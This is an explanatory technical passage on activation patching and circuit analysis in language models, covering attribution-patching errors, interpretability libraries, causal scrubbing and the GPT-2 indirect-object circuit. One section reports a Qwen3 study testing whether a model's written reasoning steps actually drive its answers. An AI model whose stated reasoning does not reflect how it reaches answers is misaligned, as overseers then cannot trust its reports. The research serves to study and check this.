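Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of such underestimates. One is saturation, which mainly affects the queries and keys that determine attention weights. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is 8 higher than the second's in the run where the researcher takes the gradient. The attention weight on the first position is about 0.9997, and small changes in the score hardly affect it. If the patch lowers the score difference to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.003.

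The other cause is cancellation. A component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.9, the total is 0.1. A 5% error in the indirect effect can make it −1.995 and the estimated total 0.005, a twentieth of the true value.

Their improved method, AtP\*, has a correction for each problem. For queries and keys, it calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To reduce cancellation, it runs one extra backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, and then averages the absolute values of the estimates. An indirect effect that passes through the blocked layer can't cancel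 the direct effect in that pass.

In an example on Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from the first correction. The evidence for the second is less clear. Kramár and colleagues highlight three MLP neurons whose effects were seriously underestimated without it. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, which is a clear sign of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the underestimate, it must have been between indirect effects.

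They recommend patching each component exactly, starting with those that have the largest estimates. The researcher can also patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to set a probable upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

### Measuring and correcting the error

Researchers can also reduce the error by applying integrated gradients to the activation, along a path from its corrupted to its clean value. With enough steps, this gives the exact effect of patching that component, but each component needs its own series of passes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calculates that 10 steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and that a whole task would take about 25 days on one GPU. Moving all the components together takes only one series of passes, but the result includes interactions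 between components, so it no longer estimates the effect of patching one alone.

Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the approximation. With δ for the change in the activation and g for the gradient:

true change = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The product δᵀHδ is a single number that measures how much the relationship curves in the direction of the patch. Software can calculate it with one extra backward pass, without building the whole matrix.

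The size of this term compared with the original estimate is their reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

If the original estimate is 0.4 and the new term is 0.2, the corrected estimate is 0.6 and R is 0.5. An R near 0 suggests that the original estimate is sound, while an R near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

They also looked at where the curvature comes from. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network after the neuron was 2 to 66 times that of the nonlinear function the neuron's value passes through next, and the two had almost no correlation (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with that function's curvature gave errors of over 750%. They conclude that fixes aimed at one nearby step, such as recalculating the attention weights, can't remove most of the error.

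The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The method in the fourth column splits the patch into five smaller steps and corrects each one. It takes the same amount of compute as integrated gradients with ten steps when both run one head at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
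|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too expensive |

The correction works very well for the indirect object task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia, a single correction more than doubled the error, because the patch changed the activation too much for the second-order approximation to be accurate. On factual questions, the error stayed above 40% with every method. A researcher working on those tasks should patch the important heads exactly, whichever estimate they start from.

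Without a correction, attribution patching can greatly underestimate a head's effect. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the cutoff of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest, so a researcher who checked the score would have known that the estimate might be wrong.

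The score is less precise when used to flag inaccurate estimates in general. In one test on Pythia-410M, the cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones were that far off. In another test on the same model, the same cutoff flagged only 7% of components, so the right cutoff probably depends on the setup.

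Zhang and Wang also compared their correction with AtP\*. For attention heads in Pythia-410M, the typical error was 4.4% with plain attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with their correction. However, they had to write their own version of AtP\*, which they describe as blocking gradients from components whose behaviour changes under the patch, whereas the original blocks gradients one layer at a time. They also measured the outputs of heads, while the most useful part of AtP\* is for queries and keys. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the original method.

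The correction often makes little difference when the goal is to find candidates. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the estimates and the true effects (Kendall's τ) was 0.568 without the correction and 0.567 with it. Plain attribution patching's top 20 heads included 19 of the 20 with the largest true effects, and the correction added the last one. The correction is more useful to someone who plans to report the estimates themselves or must decide exactly which heads to include in an explanation.

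In an October follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Minxing Zheng observe that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. So instead they patch a small number of components exactly and use the measured errors to adjust the estimates for the others. This fits easily into the usual procedure, since careful researchers patch the top candidates anyway.

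### Software

The loop in the pseudocode has to store and overwrite values inside the model. PyTorch, the framework researchers use to run most open models, lets a user do this by attaching functions called hooks, which can read or change the output of any module. Hooks are enough for patching a whole layer. Patching a single head is more awkward because most model code computes all the heads in a layer together, so the user has to find that head's slice of a larger vector.

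TransformerLens is the usual choice for small and medium-sized models. It gives each supported model the same named access points, including the output of every head, the MLP neurons before and after their nonlinear function, and the residual stream after each layer. A user can store all activations with one command and reuse the same patching code on another model. Zhang and Wang used it for models from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B. It also gives access to gradients, and the attribution patching formula takes one line of code once the activations and gradients are stored. Its main limitation is that it works only with supported models. By default, it also rearranges some weights without changing the predictions, so internal values may differ from those in the original code.

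nnsight works with PyTorch models in general. The user writes the intervention as ordinary code inside a block, referring to the model's own modules by name, so the names differ from one model family to the next. This makes it better suited to new or unusual models. It can also send an experiment to a remote service that hosts large open models, which helps researchers who can't run them on their own hardware.

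pyvene is designed for describing interventions as reusable settings that a researcher can save and share. It also supports interventions with trainable parts, for example to search for the direction in the residual stream that carries a variable. A smaller library, graphpatch, has separate operations for recording an activation, replacing it and setting it to zero, and its page graphpatch's *What is activation patching?* demonstrates a complete patch in a few lines. For features instead of heads or layers, researchers can use circuit-tracer, Anthropic's library for attribution graphs.

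For the sentence about Mary and John, TransformerLens is the easiest place to start, because its access points match the components named in published work on GPT-2 small. nnsight is usually the better option for a recent model that TransformerLens doesn't support. With either library, the user should rerun the bug checks after changing models, since token positions, layer names and the order of operations may differ.

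## What a patching result does and does not show

What a patching effect implies about the patched component depends on the direction of the patch, what the two prompts share, and how the rest of the model responds to the change.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Denoising tests whether a site's clean activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests can give opposite results.

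In both circuits, components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. Suppose each component has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In the AND circuit, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1. In the OR circuit, one of them is enough.

| Patch | Values of A and B | C in the AND circuit | C in the OR circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise A | 1 and 0 | 0, not restored | 1, restored |
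| Noise A | 0 and 1 | 0, broken | 1, not broken |

Patching B gives the same results as patching A, and patching C itself always changes the output. A sweep over all three components therefore finds the following:

| Circuit | Denoising finds | Noising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C only | A, B and C |
| C = A OR B | A, B and C | C only |

A real model can contain both structures, so neither direction alone is sure to find every component, and even running both may not be enough. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both 1, or if a third component, E, is 1. Denoising A gives (1 AND 0) OR 0, which is 0, so the output isn't restored. Noising A gives (0 AND 1) OR 1, which is 1, so the output doesn't change. The same is true of B, so both sweeps miss A and B, although together they can produce the behaviour without E. To find them, a researcher has to patch two components at once,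 and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs.

A null result is therefore easy to misread. In the AND circuit, denoising A leaves the output unchanged even though A holds half of the relevant information. Yet *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for people without a technical background, says that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

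A positive result from denoising has a different limitation, which is that it can miss other parts of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts are random English words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron needs both the head's output and the embedding of "Peace", and restoring one component at a time never supplies both.

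The neuron's clean activation restores the behaviour by itself because the model computed it from clean earlier activations, so it already includes the head's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda say that a set of components that restores the behaviour is a cross-section of the circuit, meaning that everything relevant passes through it. Such a set may leave out most of the components that helped produce the behaviour.

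Path patching can show how components connect. It changes what one component receives from another and leaves the other connections alone. Suppose patching component A and patching component B both change the output. B may pass on A's signal, or A may affect the output directly while B also amplifies A's signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching can distinguish them because the direct connection from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

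### The prompts define the question

Patching exchanges activations between two runs, so it can only detect components whose activations differ between them. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the same sentence about the Colosseum can be used to ask three different questions:

| Pair of prompts | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" and "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Where the model represents the language |
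| "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" | Where it handles the landmark and recalls its location |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of" | Where it determines which fact about the landmark to recall |

Patching misses components that do the same thing on both prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses any that represent that the answer should be a country, even if the model couldn't complete either sentence without them.

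If the researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John, both prompts contain a repeated name, so patching components that detect only that some name is repeated will have no effect. To find these components, the researcher needs a corrupted prompt without a repeated name, such as one in which "Alice" gives the drink.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with prompts that differ only slightly, because small differences narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a hypothesis about a whole circuit, they recommend varying everything the hypothesis covers.

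Mean ablation has a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues point out that replacing a head's output with its mean over a set of texts removes only what varies across those texts. If every text repeats a name, the mean still carries the information that a name is repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names.

### Other components can compensate

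Something similar to the OR circuit happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that normally copy "Mary" to the output, other heads, which they call backup heads, began to copy it instead. The model's answer after the ablation therefore depends partly on heads that contribute little in a normal run, and the heads that normally copy the name look less important than they are.

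*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers during factual recall. When the researchers ablated one layer, another changed its contribution to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure from that work that other components replace about 0.7 of the lost contribution. If a head adds 1 to the logit difference and the others replace 0.7 of it, ablation lowers the score by only 0.3. A researcher who took 0.3 as the head's contribution would underestimate it by a factor of more than three. Heimersheim and Nanda don't consider the problem fatal because the head would still show up in a sweep.

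*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect outside hand-built tasks, using a million tokens of ordinary text and every attention head in Pythia-1B. The researchers replaced each head's output with its output on other text, then compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct contribution

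If the direct contribution falls by 1 and the logit falls by 0.3, self-repair is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7. This was averaged for each head over the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest, so that the average measured the loss of something the head really did. The loss of many heads in later layers was partly repaired, but removing them usually still had a small, noticeable effect.

A small drop after an ablation has at least two possible explanations. The component may have contributed little, or other components may have made up for its loss. *Causal Interventions*, a set of online notes on these methods, recommends removing the suspected backup together with the original component. If removing both has a much larger effect than their separate effects would suggest, compensation is likely. This test works only for backups the researcher has thought of.

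### States the model never produces

An intervention can also break a behaviour simply by damaging the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, warns that when a patch pushes a model's activations far outside their normal range, the resulting failure is weak evidence of which components carry out the behaviour.

Zero ablation is the clearest case of patching in an unnatural value. Suppose a head writes a value close to 5 in some direction on every text, and later layers have adapted to this constant. The value carries no information about Mary or John, but setting it to zero may still ruin the prediction. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a reason their zero-ablation results were noisy. Replacing the value with its mean avoids this problem, but the mean can be unnatural too. If a component's value is always either +3 or −3, its mean may be 0, which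 it never takes.

Activations from a real prompt are usually safer because the model has produced them before, but patching can combine them with other activations in a new way. When a researcher patches one head's output from a sentence about Anna into a sentence about Mary, later layers receive evidence for both names at once, which may not happen on any ordinary text. Heimersheim and Nanda claim only that patching between prompts tends to disturb the model less than ablation does.

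### Finding a fact and editing it

A patching result may correctly show where a model carries some information and still be a poor guide to changing the model. The best-known example comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

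Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15 of the model's 48. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. When the researchers restored an early state but held the MLPs at their corrupted values, it lost its effect, so it seems that the MLPs need to process the information.

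"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token. The paper tests this with ROME, a method that slightly changes one MLP's weights so that the layer responds to a chosen subject with a new fact. For example, ROME can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. On a set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. However, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer achieved 99.6%, so a successful edit is not by itself strong evidence that the method found where the old fact was stored.

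In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether layers with larger tracing effects are easier to edit, as they should be if editing works best where the fact is stored. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J already knew, they measured how much restoring each part of the network brought the answer back, then used ROME at nine layers and measured how well each edit worked.

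Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

A ceiling effect may explain part of this result. Except in the last layer, the average edit achieved more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship came when they edited the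 model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others, so many layers could hold a given fact even though only some do. The paper objects to treating a successful edit as confirmation of where the model stored a fact, but it doesn't conclude that the tracing results were wrong. Tracing identified the last token of the subject as important, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. The evidence comes from short English factual prompts and models no larger than GPT-J, so the relationship between tracing and editing may be different in current models.

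### Patching a single direction

Replacing a whole activation changes everything it contains. Researchers who want to isolate one variable, such as whether the repeated name came first or second, can patch along a single direction instead. With v for a vector of length 1, and h and h′ for the activations in the current run and the other run:

patched h = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Patching along a direction v sets the activation's component along v to its value from the other run and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search, which uses gradients to search for a direction whose patch changes the output as intended.

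Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can pass this test even though the model doesn't use it. Their toy network takes a number x, multiplies it by (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, and combines them with weights (0, 2, 1) to get the output:

x → (x, 0, x) → 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

The third value carries the signal. The first is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if something changed it.

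Suppose the current input is 1 and the other input is 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and a patch that transfers the input should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third value, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First value, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second together, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

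In the last row, the amount of v is 1/√2 in the current run and 5/√2 in the other. The difference is 4/√2, and multiplying it by v gives (2, 2, 0), which the patch adds to (1, 0, 1). This difference comes from the disconnected value, and the patch turns half of the change in that value into a change in the dormant value. The output is what a researcher would hope to see, but it comes from a pathway that the network never uses. Both patches that give 5 create hidden states that no input could produce, so an unnatural state alone doesn't identify the misleading patch.

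Makelov and colleagues then found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, to try to make the model give the wrong name. They searched for a direction inside the MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0), which sits between the heads that steer attention and the heads that copy the name. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The MLP has 3,072 internal values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its internal dimensions are disconnected from its output.

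| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

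A fall of more than 100% means the model scored the wrong name higher on average. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the entire MLP slightly helped the model get the right answer. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part. In the residual stream, "disconnected" means not read by the three heads that copy the name, since every part of the stream can be read by at least one later component.

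The researchers tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so the MLP direction wasn't merely fitted to particular sentences. They still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

They also suggest an explanation for the editing result. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, changing a single direction of the MLP's activation closely reproduced the effect of a ROME edit. The effect almost disappeared when they removed that direction's disconnected part. ROME may therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

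### The reply, and what remains disputed

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions exist and are probably common, but reject the word "illusion". Some of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues criticised.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that a direction can fail the test even when everyone agrees it is right. In the toy network, (0, 0, 1) is the direction that carries the signal, but part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), is disconnected, because 2 × (−0.4) + 1 × 0.8 = 0. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched with this vector, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction kept 20% of its effect.

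That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the vector is about (0, 0.894, 0.447), the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the right direction keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but this calculation gives the opposite result.

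Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish the right direction from the misleading one in the toy network. The misleading direction also keeps its whole effect, because in a network with one output, every direction but one is at least partly disconnected. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where it gave very different results for the MLP and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that reporting the percentage fall in logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, even though the probability has barely changed.

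This warning about the measure is fair, but GPT-2 small is much more confident than that. A 46.7% fall in its average logit difference would lower the odds in favour of the right name from more than 30:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a change of this size is significant because several components normally contribute to the task, and three such changes would make the model favour the wrong name.

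Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that changed a model's answer from one fact to another, training each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a search can succeed just by finding a direction that produces the second answer, which would not show how the model recalls facts in general. They would instead train on many facts and test on others.

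When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2, patching along the direction they found in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70% of predictions, while patching along the one they found in the MLP flipped about 4%. Both groups conclude that this MLP has little to do with the order of the names, so they agree on more than their titles suggest.

Wu and colleagues still disagree with Makelov and colleagues about what it means when a patch works through a normally inactive pathway. They regard it as a real fact about how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two useful signals that normally cancel out, which a patch along one direction would separate, but they consider this unlikely. This is partly because their argument predicts such directions in almost any MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising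 if all of those MLPs took part.

The dispute also depends on whether heads and MLPs are the right units for an explanation. In the toy network, rotating the hidden values makes the misleading direction look like the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues reject a similar rotation in GPT-2 because it would mix different components, but they admit they have no definition of the true explanation. For practical work, they recommend searching in the residual stream, which is the only source of earlier results for later layers at that position. They also recommend checking more than a direction's effect on the output.

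### Written reasoning in Qwen3

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses patching to find out whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about invented names and questions that required two to six lookups. The model wrote the result of each lookup as a numbered step, then gave its answer.

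For each step, the researchers changed one fact in the prompt so that the step would produce a different name and lead to a different, known answer. At layer 8 of 36, they took the activations from the tokens where the model wrote the new name and copied them into the matching tokens of the original run, then let the model continue. They called a step load-bearing only if the model then gave the predicted answer, so a patch that merely confused the model didn't count.

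| Intervention | Runs with the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patching the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patching the written step | 76.9% |
| Patching the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Editing the text of the written step | 88.2% |

Patching the same activations into random positions provides a floor, since this still produced the predicted answer in 11.3% of runs. Patching the fact in the prompt is meant to provide a ceiling, here 83%, because it changes the information from which the model derives the step. Measured from the floor, the effect at the written steps was (76.9 − 11.3) / (83 − 11.3), or about 91% of the available effect. The paper reports 96% of the ceiling, but 76.9 divided by 83 is about 93%.

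Editing the text exceeded the ceiling, so the ceiling is not a strict limit. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing, the usual test of whether written reasoning matters, overstates how often the reasoning matters. On matched cases, 111 steps passed only the text test and 14 passed only the patching test, a difference of 11.4 percentage points. The difference was largest on the easiest questions, which needed two lookups (20.2 points, compared with 6.6 for questions that needed six).

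Another explanation is that the patch is a weaker intervention. Editing a word changes its representation in every layer, while the patch leaves the original representation in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. The patch also loses part of a name when the two names have different numbers of tokens. Some steps may therefore have failed the patching test even though the answer depended on them, so errors in the text test may not explain the whole gap.

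In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 54.8% of steps were load-bearing at the best middle layer. The share fell from 68.4% for questions with two lookups to 29.7% for those with six. The researchers interpret this fall as a sign that the written reasoning becomes less connected to the answer as questions get harder. That may be right, but the fall could also mean that patches of any kind work less well on six-lookup questions. The 83% ceiling can't rule this out because it comes from the larger model, and there is no matching ceiling for six-lookup questions in the smaller one.

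## Testing a whole explanation

A patching experiment measures the effect of one site. An explanation of how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" has to cover many heads and the connections between them, which together form a circuit. Researchers piece the circuit together from many experiments, then test it as a whole, because it can be missing something important even if each part is right.

### Path patching

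Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which tests one connection at a time, to study the sentence about Mary and John. Their replacement sentences keep the same template but use three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", so no name repeats. To test the connection from head A to a later head B, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run both sentences and store the activations.
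2. Calculate what B would receive on the original sentence if A's output came from the replacement sentence. All other attention heads keep their original outputs, so the change can reach B only directly or through MLPs.
3. Run the original sentence again with this changed input to B, let everything after B compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

Suppose the residual stream has a value of 5 in some direction, of which A wrote 2 and other components wrote 3. On the replacement sentence, A writes −1. The researcher substitutes this value only in B's input, so B receives −1 + 3 = 2 while other components still receive 5. If the logit difference falls, the connection from A to B matters. The researcher can also change only B's query, key or value, or measure A's direct effect on the output by using the final logits in place of B.

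### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They first patched the path from each head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large fall in the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large rise.

To test whether the first three heads copy the name they attend to, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by one head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each of these heads, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output for heads 10.7 and 11.10, the name was among the top five 98% of the time, so these heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.

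Next, the researchers looked for heads that influence the queries of the copying heads, and found four. These heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and steer the copying heads away from "John". They depend on other heads, at the second "John", that detect the repetition.

| Group | Number of heads | Where they act | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | "went", after the first "John" | Record that the preceding token was "John" |
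| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | 7 | Second "John" | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | 4 | Final "to" | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Final "to" | Copy the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Final "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

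The heads at the second "John" mostly pass on where the name first occurred, rather than the name itself. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences where the repeated name first occurred in the other place. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with different names in the same places, it fell by less than 8% as much.

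The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. These figures understate its size because the researchers left all the MLPs in place. They could remove any single MLP except the first without much harm, but the model couldn't do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads route the names, but explains little about what the MLPs contribute.

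### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average output over the three-name sentences. With F for the mean logit difference, M for the full model and C for the circuit, they measured faithfulness as the gap between the two:

|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

Since F(M) is 3.56, the circuit keeps 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

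A faithful circuit can still miss half of the mechanism if the model has a second circuit that does the same job, as in the OR example. The omission shows up only when the researcher removes the first circuit from the model and the behaviour survives. The completeness criterion therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar whenever the same set of heads K is missing from both:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K in C

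Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. But a search that added one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible found sets with differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference, so the circuit fails the completeness test. These sets mixed heads from several groups in no obvious pattern, and readers could not have predicted them from the diagram of the groups.

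Minimality checks for unnecessary parts. For each head v, there must be some set K such that removing v after K changes the score:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large for some K

Every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This standard is lenient because 1% is only about 0.04 and the researchers could choose a different K for each head. They needed some freedom to choose K because a backup head does nothing until the name movers are removed. When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

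The researchers also scored a simpler circuit of thirteen heads, with no backup or negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. Someone judging by faithfulness alone would prefer it, even though it leaves out two heads that strongly affect the output. It did much worse than the larger circuit on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but the step-by-step search found equally serious failures in both circuits.

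### Causal scrubbing

These three scores test which heads belong to the circuit, but not whether each head does what its label describes. Swapping in outputs from sentences with different names in the same places tests this more directly, because it checks whether only location matters. In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research developed this idea into a general method called causal scrubbing.

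The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about which property of the text each part of the model depends on. They then replace each part's output with its output on a randomly chosen text that has the same property. For parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, the replacement can come from any text. The researcher repeats this for the inputs of each part, and so on back to the tokens, choosing a text separately for every path through the network. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do the task about as well as before.

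To test the claim that the S-inhibition heads signal only which of the first two names was repeated, researchers can replace their outputs on the sentence about Mary and John with their outputs on "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The second name is the repeated one in both sentences, so if the claim is right, the swap should not change the logit difference. But Wang and colleagues found that these heads also carry a weaker signal about the repeated name itself. After the swap, this signal would steer the name movers away from "Tom" instead of "John", so the logit difference should fall somewhat, which would show that the claim is wrong.

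If a scrub fails, at least two activations that the hypothesis treats as equivalent are not equivalent for this task. The failure doesn't show which ones, so the researcher has to scrub one part at a time to find the mistake. Mixing outputs from many texts may also put the model in an unnatural state, which can greatly lower the score of a roughly correct hypothesis.

A successful scrub is good evidence only if the hypothesis allowed many replacements. The claim that every part depends on the entire text allows none, so it always passes. A wrong hypothesis can also pass if its errors cancel in the average.

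The full scrubbing method is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Most researchers use a faithfulness score instead.

### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller and colleagues kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and changed how they tested it. Such a test involves several choices, including whether to ablate heads or connections, what values to put in their place, and whether to treat token positions separately. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

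Ablating connections instead of heads gave much higher scores. When the ablations also followed the circuit's token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. This is awkward because that version of the test matches the original hypothesis best. Using activations from another sentence instead of an average lowered the score, and so did ablating at every position. Some versions gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

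As with single patches, the result also depended on whether the researchers averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 3.5 / 4.1, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower and more stable numbers but hides how much the scores vary between sentences. The circuit matches the model well on average but badly on many single sentences. In Miller and colleagues' results, the middle half of the individual scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

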